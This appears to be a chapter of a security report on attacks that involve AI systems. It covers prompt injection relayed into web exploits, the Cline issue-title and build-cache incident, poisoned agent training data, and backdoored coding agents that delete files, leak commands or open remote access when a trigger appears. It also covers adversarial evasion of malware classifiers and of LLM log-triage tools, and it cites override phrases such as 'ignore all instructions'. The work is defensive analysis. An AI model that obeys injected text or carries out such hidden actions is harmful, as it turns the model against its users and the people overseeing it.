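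Those examples describe what an attacker could aim for, not how often such attacks succeed. Someone who already controls the machine can rewrite its memory fairly easily, but choosing which parameters to change is harder because no single parameter holds a particular piece of advice. It might be more practical to prepare an altered model in advance and load its parameters in place of the originals.

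Damaging a model is much easier than making it behave as an attacker wants. In 2025, Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. The attack repeatedly accesses some rows of memory, which can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. A single flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

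One bit can do so much because of the way computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f, which give the value

± (1 + f/1024) × 2^(e − 15)

For any parameter smaller than 2, the highest bit of the exponent is 0. Flipping it to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the parameter by 2^16, or 65,536. A parameter of 0.02 becomes about 1,311, which can swamp the other numbers in the calculation.

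The attacker in this experiment needed to run a program on the same graphics processor as the victim, but didn't need control of the whole machine. Some cloud services let customers share processors in this way. The memory's error correction also had to be off. Turning it on prevents the attack but slows processing somewhat. Operators would quickly notice a classifier that is suddenly wrong 99% of the time, so the method suits sabotage better than a hidden backdoor.

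Changing the parameters may not be worth the effort for an attacker who already controls the host machine, because altering the model's input or replacing its answers would often be simpler, as in the invented example of the help-desk server. Parameters changed in memory are harder to find, because the software and the checkpoint on the disk both pass inspection. But the change disappears when the server reloads the original file, unless the attacker has tampered with something that survives a restart, such as the firmware.

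## How injected text and poisoned models set off ordinary intrusions

In the break-ins described so far, attackers reached a model by hacking, but they can also start with the model and use it to break into a company's systems. An attacker who can't log in to those systems can often still send text to the model. If the model turns that text into a database query, a web page or a command, the attacker can exploit decades-old flaws in the systems that process it.

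### Old web flaws behind a model

Suppose the help-desk assistant can look up orders. A customer asks a question in plain English, the model writes a database query, and the software runs it. The company's programmers may have protected every form on the website against SQL injection, but those protections don't cover queries the model writes.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe eight kinds of web attack that can involve a model. They cite documented examples of five and constructed the other three by analogy. The flaw usually exists already, and the model carries the attacker's influence to a component that accepts the model's output without checking it.

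Pedro and colleagues studied a chatbot built with LangChain whose database account could read every table and run any type of command. An outsider with no database access could ask in ordinary English for the contents of a table, and the model would write the query. Telling the model to refuse dangerous operations didn't reliably help, because prompt injection could override that instruction.

In another version, the attacker adds a record to a jobs database instead of messaging the chatbot. The record's text is an instruction to the model. When somebody else later asks about vacancies, the chatbot reads the record and answers that there are none. A filter that looks for database commands would probably accept the record, since it contains only English.

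*Cross-site scripting* is a flaw in which a website displays someone's text without making it harmless, so a visitor's browser runs any script the text contains. The script acts with the visitor's login and may be able to steal the token that keeps them logged in. In a demonstration against the chat site of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, the prompt contained such a script only in encoded form. The model decoded the script in its answer, which the site displayed as live page code.

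In that demonstration, the script ran in the browser of whoever submitted the prompt, so an attacker would have to get the victim to submit it. The danger is greater if the software saves the model's output and shows it to other people. At the help-desk company, for example, a customer's message could lead the model to write a script into a ticket summary, and the script would run in the browser of the employee who opens the ticket.

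Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a small web application in which a model can use tools, to test *server-side request forgery*, an attack that makes a server send web requests on the attacker's behalf, possibly to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. Across five scenarios, susceptibility varied substantially among the seven models tested. They conclude that the application's design creates the weakness, while the choice of model strongly affects how often an attack succeeds. They didn't run similar tests of database injection or cross-site scripting, so the paper shows that these attacks are possible but not how often they work.

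There is some evidence that such weaknesses are common in the frameworks that connect models to other programs. The paper cites LLMSmith, a project that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 of these frameworks by tracing paths from a user's input, through the model, to functions that run code. Eleven of the 20 received identifiers in the public catalogue of software flaws.

### Why prompt injection has no equivalent of the SQL fix

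The complete fix for SQL injection is a *parameterised query*, which sends the command and the data separately. The database determines what the command does before it fills in details such as a customer's name. If someone types a database command instead of a name, the database searches for a customer whose name matches that text.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models can't offer the same guarantee. A model predicts the next token from its whole input, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Marking a document as data, or training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't create that distinction.

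In the NCSC article, David C prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that anyone whose text the model reads might be able to use its tools, and limit what those tools can do.

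SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, by which time databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. Safer defaults took about a decade of break-ins to spread, and the flaw is now rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add models to most of their applications. According to the article, there is "a good chance" that this time there will be no complete fix. This argument is based on how current models work, so a different design could change the conclusion.

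Some attacks that combine prompt injection with a conventional exploit can be fully blocked, even though prompt injection itself has no complete fix. If a website converts the model's answer to plain text before displaying it, the browser won't run a script in it, even if the attacker has fooled the model. This is the old fix for cross-site scripting, and it still works because it doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

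Databases are harder to protect. If the model only fills in blanks in queries that programmers wrote, parameterised queries still stop it from changing the command. But it could fill in another customer's number, so the database also has to check whose orders the user may see. If the model writes the whole query, there is no trusted command to keep separate from the data, so the company has to rely on limiting what the model's database account can do. An agent that runs commands as part of its job is even harder to protect, because its owner wants the same function that makes it dangerous.

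### An issue title and Cline's release credentials

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool whose makers have announced five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort *issues*, the problem reports that users file on GitHub. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, read the title of each new issue and could run commands on the project's build system. Anyone with a GitHub account could put text into the agent's input by opening an issue.

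Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed the weakness later that month and described it in *Clinejection*. The injection alone would have gained an attacker fairly little, because the maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub permissions and the only secret it could reach directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account.

The bigger danger came from the *build cache*, which stores downloaded packages so the build system doesn't have to fetch them again. The agent's job and the nightly release job shared one cache. The nightly job loaded packages from it and held the credentials for publishing Cline, so a tampered package could run in that job and steal the credentials.

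Cline used separate credentials for its nightly test versions, but anyone who stole them could still publish an official release. Two marketplaces for editor extensions tie such credentials to the publisher instead of to a single product, and on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, the nightly and official releases used the same package name.

Khan tested only the first step, on a copy of the repository, and described how the rest would work. Somebody else later published an unauthorised package. The evidence for the two is quite different:

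| Step | Khan's evidence | Evidence about the later attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes the agent run an outside program | Worked in every attempt on the copy | No public confirmation that the attacker got in this way |
| The program tampers with the shared cache | Described, with a public tool that automates it | Nightly builds failed from 31 January to 3 February in a way typical of that tool |
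| The nightly job exposes the credentials | Described | An anonymous emailer claimed on 10 February to have working credentials |
| The attacker publishes a package | Described | Happened on 17 February |

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried to reach the company three more times, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day, stopped its release jobs from using the cache and began replacing the credentials. After Khan forwarded the anonymous email, Cline replied that it had revoked every old token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

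Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, someone used the one they should have deleted to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Attackers also later targeted Trivy and LiteLLM through credentials that staff had failed to revoke, and neither attack depended on manipulating a model.

The package did little harm. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, and the package was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident didn't affect Cline's extensions for the VS Code and JetBrains editors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes a report by the security firm Socket that put normal downloads at around 90,000 a week. At that rate, eight hours would bring about 4,300 downloads, some of them by automated systems. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline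 v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that the same method could have delivered a program that steals credentials.

According to SafeDep, nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token. With what it calls high confidence, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the theft to an unknown GitHub user who had found Khan's proof of concept while Khan was still waiting for an answer. The failed builds and the anonymous email make tampering with the cache seem likely. They are weaker evidence that the attacker got in through an issue title, because an attacker who wrote to the cache by another route would have left similar traces. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious path but doesn't treat it as settled.

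If the attacker did take that path, the attack combined prompt injection with cache tampering, and neither would have been enough alone. Prompt injection alone would have gained a key for using Claude. Tampering with the cache required running a program on Cline's build system, which a stranger normally can't do. An attacker might still have stolen the token another way, such as by phishing a maintainer, but the agent would have removed the need to fool a person.

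### Setup instructions that steer a coding agent

Developers routinely ask a coding agent to download a project and get it running. The agent reads the setup instructions and installs the packages they call for, so anyone who influences its choice of package may be able to run code on the machine. The agent can't rely on spotting a malicious package, because the install command may show only the package's name and source. Khan notes that Claude had no chance to inspect the code that ran during the Cline test.

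eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration from June 2026 by 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla. The researchers prepared a harmless-looking repository and had Claude Code set it up. Routine steps led the agent to fetch and run a program from elsewhere, which gave the researchers remote control of the developer's machine. Since the harmful program was stored outside the repository, a scan of the repository's files could easily have missed it. This was a proof of concept, so it doesn't indicate how often an agent would fall for the trick.

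*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports two real-world attacks on users of these tools. In one, the security company Forever Security found an instruction file in a Downloads folder, written to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. The other was more conventional and didn't depend on the model following malicious instructions, because the attacker replaced the tool itself. On 29 October, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace run by Cursor, an AI code editor.

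*Trojan Horse* (2026) measures how well planted repository content works when an attacker can keep revising it. The researchers' program, TrojanForge, plants content in a repository, tests it on a coding agent and tries again if it fails. Its success depended on the goal:

| Attacker's goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Insert a backdoor into the code | 94.1% |
| Tamper with the project | 85.3% |
| Steal data | 76.5% |
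| Destroy data | 44.1% |

When the content was placed at random and written only once, it succeeded in stealing data 2.9% of the time and never succeeded in destroying it. TrojanForge needed about eight tries per repository on average for those two goals, compared with five for inserting a backdoor. The high success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can practice on a copy of the victim's agent, which isn't hard when the agent is a public coding tool.

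All these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 34, so the test set probably contained only 34 repositories. The four rates also average 75%, the same as the overall rate for DeepSeek's agent program, the most vulnerable one tested, so the table may show close to the worst case. However, inserting a backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time in every setting.

### When an injection becomes training data

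A planted instruction normally affects an agent only while it is in the agent's input. It can have a lasting effect if developers record the agent's actions and train another model on them. Developers often collect training data this way because human demonstrations are expensive. A strong *teacher* model carries out tasks, and a smaller *student* model learns to imitate it.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, call the resulting attack *environment poisoning*. The attacker adds text to a web page or tool that the teacher uses, and the text makes the teacher send private information to an outside server. The recording of this then goes into the training set as an example of good work. The attacker doesn't need access to the training set, so an edited web page like the hobbyist's would be enough if the teacher visited it.

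The researchers tested this route and direct poisoning of the training set on two standard benchmarks for agents. τ-Bench simulates customer service with tools, and WebArena has agents complete tasks on websites. The main models had 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Route | Test | Poisoned examples | Agent leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | τ-Bench | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Direct poisoning | WebArena | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
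| Poisoned environment | τ-Bench | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | WebArena | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% |

In the poisoned-environment tests, the injected text was the trigger, so some of these leaks would have happened without poisoned training. Before training, the same text succeeded 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The poisoned training clearly made the students more likely to follow it, but part of the increase may reflect greater general skill. In the web experiment, the student completed 0.6% of ordinary tasks before training and 16.3% afterwards. An agent that can hardly use a website may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. A student trained on clean recordings would be a fairer comparison.

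Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples on τ-Bench, models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters leaked data more than 99% of the time, compared with 47% for the 3-billion-parameter model. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a natural-sounding trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time, while a random string of the same length succeeded 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues saw a similar difference between ordinary and rare triggers when they poisoned the earlier stage of training.

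Boisvert and colleagues tested whether four *guardrail models*, which read text and flag unsafe content, could catch the bad recordings. On directly poisoned data, none caught more than 8% of the harmful examples, and the one that caught the most also flagged over half of the innocent τ-Bench examples. Many of those contained addresses and card numbers because customer service involves them. Sending data to a server is also normal for an agent, and it becomes suspicious only in light of the customer's request.

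The best result was on the poisoned web recordings, where a guardrail called AprielGuard caught 69.3% with no false alarms. That would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples. The researchers consider this more than enough to compromise a model, but their direct poisoning tests leave some doubt, because 380 falls between 225, the fewest examples that had any effect, and 454, which gave almost complete success.

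Further training on as many as 5,000 clean examples didn't remove the backdoor. The τ-Bench agents still leaked data more than 90% of the time, and the WebArena agents did so every time. However, the models' initial training data had been heavily poisoned, at rates of 50% and 25%. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a different backdoor with 100,000 clean examples, so the smaller amount of clean data here could also explain part of the difference in results.

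### Coding agents with a hidden command

An attacker can also train a harmful agent and give it away. Many people run free models on their own computers, often versions that strangers have adapted for a particular task. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

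*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack that used backdoors implanted in two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on ordinary computers. The trigger was a string in something the agent read while working, such as a project file. When the agent read the string, it issued a harmful tool call. The *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, carried out the call like any other.

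The training data came from about 2,400 coding tasks that a larger model had solved correctly. The researchers added poisoned examples equal to 25% or 50% of the number of clean ones. They paired each poisoned example with a copy that had no trigger and no harmful action, to teach the model to take the harmful action only when the trigger was present. Because of these copies, poisoned examples made up only a quarter of the final training mix in the 50% setting.

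They then hid the trigger in five popular GitHub repositories outside the training data and gave the agents ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the harmful action succeeded.

| Harmful action | 4B model, 25% poison | 4B model, 50% poison | 9B model, 25% poison | 9B model, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leak the commands that the user runs | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
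| Open the computer to remote control | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

Without the trigger, the models almost never took the harmful action. The one exception was the larger model with the remote-control backdoor, which did so in 5% of trials at the higher poison rate.

These backdoors needed far more poison than the ones in *Malice in Agentland*. In a test, the command-leaking backdoor never worked on the new repositories at poison rates of 10% or less, though at some of those rates it worked on tasks like those in the training data. A contractor who slips a few poisoned examples into someone else's dataset would probably fail to install this kind of backdoor, but an attacker who publishes their own model can use as much poison as they like.

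The attack also depended on the model's written reasoning. The poisoned examples included a sentence or two in which the model acknowledged the trigger and the action it was about to take. When the researchers left those sentences out, the attack's success rate on new repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Defenders can look for such sentences if they can see the reasoning. A user who reads only the agent's final reply might see only the result of the task they asked for.

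Installing the backdoor made the agents worse at ordinary coding, which could have discouraged people from using them. Syros and colleagues repaired much of the damage with a short round of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards correct solutions. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the backdoor lowered the smaller model's score from 31.0% to 24.1%. The extra training raised it to 35.6%, and the backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time.

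The larger model recovered less. Its final score was 36.5% on that benchmark, compared with 40.9% for the clean version, and 47.3% on a benchmark of real software fixes, compared with 54.3%. However, it beat the clean version on the terminal benchmark when tasks that timed out are excluded. A poisoned model can therefore outperform the original, but the experiment doesn't show that an attacker can reliably produce one that does.

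The researchers take the backdoor's survival as evidence that training for good behaviour is not an effective defence. But their repair stage ran for only 12 steps on the smaller model and 22 on the larger, and they used it to restore coding skill, so the backdoor's survival is weak evidence about what a defender's much longer training would do.

An attacker who publishes a model doesn't know which harness the victim will use. The researchers created their training examples with Claude Code, where the backdoors worked 97% of the time on the smaller model and 91% on the larger in a separate comparison. Without any changes, the smaller and larger models carried out the harmful action 74% and 77% of the time in Pi, an open-source harness, and 37% and 63% of the time in OpenAI's Codex. Standard tool-call formats make it easier to switch models and also help a backdoor keep working after the switch.

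These rates apply only after a victim has installed the poisoned model and the agent has read the trigger, and the attacker has to arrange both. Promoting a new model under an unknown name could take a while, whereas breaking into the account that publishes a popular model would reach people who already trust it.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model for that kind of break-in. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten *neurons*, a network's small units, could give a capable agent a hidden harmful action. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) calls the technique Lazarus. Each neuron can involve thousands of parameters, but the edit is tiny compared with the whole model. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents can detect these edits by examining the parameters,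 which would help a user who has the model file checked before running it.

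## How adversarial inputs weaken machine-learning security tools

An attacker can get past a machine-learning spam filter or malware scanner by getting it to label a malicious message or file as harmless. The model doesn't have to run a command or leak data. The attacker writes the input that the tool judges, and can often test it on a copy of the tool first. Companies use machine learning for detection because lists of known malware miss new versions, but attackers can fool the classifier too.

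An attacker may be able to weaken a malware detection system by fooling only a minor component. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail checks attachments. Gmail first runs a quick scan for known malware. Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so a model called Magika then helps identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika doesn't look for malware, but if it mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF can go to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs.

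### The smallest change that alters the verdict

The standard definition of evasion treats it as a search for the smallest change that alters the classifier's verdict. If x is the original file and O(x) is the verdict on it, the attacker looks for

δ = the smallest z for which O(x + z) ≠ O(x)

and sends x + δ. "Smallest" can mean the fewest bytes changed in a file or the faintest change to a photograph.

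This definition works well for images, since a picture with a few altered pixels is still a picture. A program with a few altered bytes may not run, and malware that doesn't run is useless to the attacker. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore add conditions. The attacker can use only changes that are possible in a real file, and the altered file x′ has to:

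- do what the original did
- look plausible to a person who inspects it
- survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests. An attack succeeds if the security tool classifies the modified program differently from the original, while both programs give the same result in every test of behaviour.

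Many detectors judge an app by a list of features, such as the permissions it requests. An attacker trying to evade one can fairly easily calculate which features to change, but building a working app with exactly those features is hard because adding code for one feature usually adds other features too.

The size of an adversarial change matters less for malware than for images. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a file with 1,000 altered bytes is as useful to the attacker as one with ten, if it still works. They still count altered bytes as a rough measure of how hard the attack is.

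### Detection before and after

Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so Nasr and colleagues could plan their changes with full knowledge of the model. They tested 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. When they ignored whether the files still worked, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. When they changed only bytes that the file format allows to vary, in seven common formats, they needed 13 bytes to reach the same rate. Such small changes can work because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file.

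Getting past all of Gmail's checks took more work. The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed and altered it to fool Magika and the simpler file-type checks. They also removed ".pdf" from its name, because that extension would have sent the file to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file to their second account. This one success shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

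*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) tested Android malware detectors, starting with 100 malicious apps that the detectors had caught. An attacker who knew the detectors' inner workings always evaded both detectors tested. In a harder test, the attacker knew nothing about the detector but could submit up to 40 altered versions of each app and see their scores. The table compares the results for apps from 2020 to 2022 with those of an earlier method, AdvDroidZero.

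| Detector | DroidBreaker, all evasions | DroidBreaker, working apps only | AdvDroidZero, all evasions | AdvDroidZero, working apps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 96% | 88% | 31% | 18% |
| SecSVM | 95% | 87% | 33% | 19% |
| APIGraph | 85% | 78% | 30% | 17% |

The "working apps" figures are estimates. The researchers ran 50 altered apps from each method on a real phone and compared their behaviour with the originals. Of these, 46 of DroidBreaker's apps and 28 of AdvDroidZero's passed. The program that Pierazzi and colleagues had released built only four of 100 apps, and none of the four ran properly until Scano and colleagues repaired the program. Earlier studies often checked only that an altered app could be installed or started, so they probably overstated the danger.

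The same team also tested the apps on about 70 commercial scanners through VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on one file. On average, 27% of the engines flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. Signing the apps with a new certificate, without changing the code, lowered the figure to 22%, so about a third of the drop came from defeating exact matches with known files, which needs no machine learning.

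An evasion rate means little without the detection rate before the attack. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that 98.35% of one set of altered Windows malware and 92.20% of another evaded EMBER, a widely used research classifier. But EMBER had caught only 42.1% of the malware in the first source collection and 73.4% in the second, so most files in the first would have evaded it unaltered.

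Phishing detectors based on language models did better in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), which tested three models on 189 phishing emails before and after adversarial rewriting. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 100% to 95.8%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 99.5% to 87.3%, which meant it missed 24 emails instead of one. Grok-3 caught all the emails both times, but it also had the lowest accuracy, 88%, on an even mix of phishing and legitimate email, so it may simply have been more likely to label any email as phishing.

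### Language models that triage logs, malware and code

Security teams receive more alerts than they can read, and some now use language models for *triage*, which means sorting alerts by urgency and summarising them. Attackers write part of the text that these models read. For example, a web server records the web address each visitor requests and the name given by the visitor's software. The visitor chooses both, so an attacker can add text to the logs without breaking in.

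*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether text inserted into logs could make GPT-4o mini label attacks as benign. Each test used synthetic logs with 120 malicious entries. A plain order to ignore earlier instructions never worked. False claims of authority worked 68% of the time, or 15% when the model's instructions warned that the log's contents were untrusted.

Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the log's own formatting made the model leave out or play down the attack in 96% of summaries. Restricting the model to fixed templates reduced this to 38%. The corrupted summaries rarely contained a "benign" label, so software that checked only for that label would have missed nearly all of them.

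GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and current leading models may well resist these attacks better. But GPT-4o mini wasn't just overlooking attacks by itself, since some kinds of added text had no effect.

Some malware now contains text aimed at AI tools. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 samples for the security company Cisco Talos and found that the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The sample in Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) failed against some of the models the company tried. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script from an attack on a target in Ukraine that included a comment asking for help to build a nuclear weapon, apparently to make an AI scanner refuse to read further. If the software around the model treats a refusal as a clean result, the malware passes. If the software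 sends the file to an analyst instead, the comment has drawn attention to the malware.

Evidence is mixed on whether misleading comments in code cause AI tools to miss security flaws. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) cites Thornton's test of eight models, in which comments claiming that code was safe had no significant overall effect, although they caused 28 individual misses. *ALIBI* (2026) found that comments consistently suppressed correct reports of flaws when the attacker tailored the comments to the detector's reasoning. Tailoring may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different tests.

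In an example from *ALIBI*, the detector had a language model play several roles in a debate. The "security researcher" pointed out a missing check. The "code author" answered that a comment in the code ruled the problem out, and the "review board" accepted that answer. The extra roles gave little protection because the argument relied on a comment that the attacker could write.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

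Malware changes constantly, so vendors retrain their detectors on new samples. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) reports that many of these samples come from threat-intelligence platforms where anyone, including an attacker, can submit files. The platforms label each file by running a set of antivirus engines on it, and security companies acquire the labelled files for training.

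An attacker can install a backdoor in a malware detector without controlling the training labels. The attacker submits harmless programs that contain a trigger, and the labeling engines correctly label them harmless. A detector trained on these files can learn to associate the trigger with harmless programs, and the attacker later adds the trigger to malware.

An attacker who controls the training labels needs very little data to weaken a malware detector. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware, falsely labeled as harmless, to a detector's training set. These samples made up only 0.5% of the set, but the evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8% after retraining.

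A conventional intrusion could give an attacker that control. Analysts routinely mark alerts as false alarms, and a company may use those decisions to retrain its detector. Someone with an analyst's stolen password could mark their own malware as harmless. Someone with access to the label database could change thousands of labels at once, much like the attacker in Bitton and colleagues' imaginary company. The damage would depend on how much weight the vendor gives to one customer's feedback and whether anyone reviews it before retraining. If a language model does the triage and its verdicts go into the training data, misleading text in a log could have a similar effect without a break-in.

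Evasion alone can also distort training data. One of the datasets that Scano and colleagues used counts an app as malicious only if more than ten VirusTotal engines flag it, and as harmless only if none do. Apps in between belong to neither group. In four of the six malware families they list, altering the apps reduced the average number of engines flagging each one from 17–23 to 6–9. A vendor following the same rule would leave many of these apps out of its training data, so its detector could not learn from them.

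Vendors can watch for such gaps with *drift detectors*, which warn when new files differ too much from the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports high success rates for attacks on the classifier and the drift detector together. It also cites evidence that such attacks depend on knowing which features the model uses. An outsider might not know this, but an intruder on the vendor's systems could find out.

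### What a lower detection rate does to a campaign

Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 phishing messages to a company whose filter catches 99% of them. **The numbers in this example are invented.** The filter lets 100 messages through. If the attacker alters the messages so that the filter catches only 60%, 4,000 get through, which is 40 times as many:

increase = (1 − detection after) ÷ (1 − detection before) = 0.40 ÷ 0.01 = 40

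A drop in detection rate multiplies the number of messages delivered by more when the filter was better to begin with. For a weaker filter, a drop of 39 points, from 60% to 21%, would not quite double the number delivered.

If each delivered message has a one-in-1,000 chance of yielding a password, 100 messages give a 9.5% chance of at least one password (1 − 0.999^100), and 4,000 messages give a 98% chance. Delivering 40 times as many messages therefore makes a break-in that needs only one password about ten times as likely. An attacker who wants as many passwords as possible can expect 40 times as many.

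The gain shrinks if the 99% detection rate comes from two independent filters, one that checks the text and one that checks the sender. If each catches 90% of the messages, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of them. The table shows what happens when the attacker weakens one or both filters.

| Situation | Messages delivered | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters catch 90%, with unrelated errors | 100 | – |
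| One filter drops to 60% | 400 | 4 times |
| Both drop to 60%, with unrelated errors | 1,600 | 16 times |
| Both drop to 60% and miss the same messages | 4,000 | 40 times |

In the last row, the company has two filters but gets no more protection than from one.

An input that fools one real model can also fool another. Nasr and colleagues trained new versions of Magika that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. Files altered by ten bytes to fool one version also fooled a second version 35% of the time. When they altered files to fool many versions at once, the success rate against a version they hadn't used came close to that of a direct attack. Two products with similar designs and training data may therefore be much less independent than they look.

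The most effective remedy was to make Gmail's version handle files differently from the public one. Gmail's version now scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model processes them. In tests, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

### Whether many signals protect real products

Security vendors can reply that a deployed product doesn't depend on one classifier, because it also checks who sent a message, where its links lead and what an attached program does when it runs. According to an analysis in Schneier (2026), *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, malware text aimed at AI scanners may confuse a language model, but pattern-matching rules and checks of the program's behaviour still work.

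Microsoft (2026) found that from February to May 2026, attackers in a phishing campaign inserted invisible characters into words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognise the words. The campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages in a day. Microsoft's email protection flagged more than 99% of the messages using layers that didn't depend on spotting these characters, including checks on the reputation of senders and links. The characters also helped expose the campaign, because ordinary email rarely contains them except in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales.

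This is good evidence for the vendors' reply, at least for bulk email, but it comes from a company describing its own product. The company doesn't report how well it detected the same messages without the invisible characters, so it's unclear how much the characters lowered detection. At the campaign's peak, 1% would have been nearly 24,000 messages a day, though other checks may have stopped some of those. A single targeted email would also leave fewer traces than this campaign, which used about 150 sender domains on its first day.

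Results from other real products are less reassuring. Gmail's several layers of defense did not stop the altered PDF, although the researchers had to defeat them one by one, and a file without an extension is less likely to be opened. On VirusTotal, around nine of the 70 engines still flagged the average altered Android app. That would protect someone who consulted all 70, but not someone whose only scanner was fooled.

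Attackers can also weaken the other signals. The senders in the 2026 campaign used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service, and Microsoft notes that its good reputation can make phishing look like ordinary marketing. Phishing sent from a supplier's hacked mailbox is even harder to spot because it comes from an address the recipient already trusts.

In the two-filter example, suppose a hijacked mailbox makes the sender filter useless. The text filter still catches 90% of messages with ordinary phishing text, so 1,000 of the 10,000 get through. Altering the text without hijacking a mailbox gets 400 through. Doing both gets 4,000 through, so the amplification factor is 4,000 ÷ 1,000, or 4.

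## How one corrupted source spreads to many systems

An attacker who poisons one model or fools one company's filter can reach more victims if their systems take data, parameters or text from the corrupted system. Several developers may train on the same dataset, several companies may build products on the same model, and one model's output may become another's training data. Agents may also share text through messages, files, a common memory or a retrieval store. The corruption spreads through these routes only if some of it survives the transfer.

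### Shared datasets and base models

Planted text in a shared dataset has to get past each developer's filters, and enough has to remain to change what the model learns. If Souly and colleagues' findings hold, the same few hundred documents might install a backdoor in a small model and a large one. Correcting the dataset later doesn't change models already trained on it.

Developers who use other people's datasets and models often can't see how they were made. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that these developers have no established way to estimate the risk they inherit.

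A backdoor in a base model also has to survive any further training a company does before it releases a product. In the earlier experiments, clean training nearly removed one backdoor but strengthened another. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, when the length of the input met a certain condition. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

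The fine-tuned model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one built from a clean model. A company that tested only this accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Training on another model's output

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In *distillation*, they train a student model to imitate a teacher model. If the student later teaches another model, the models form a chain. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that developers create some of these chains deliberately, for example by refining a model on its own answers. Other chains may form by accident because crawlers collect increasing amounts of model-written text.

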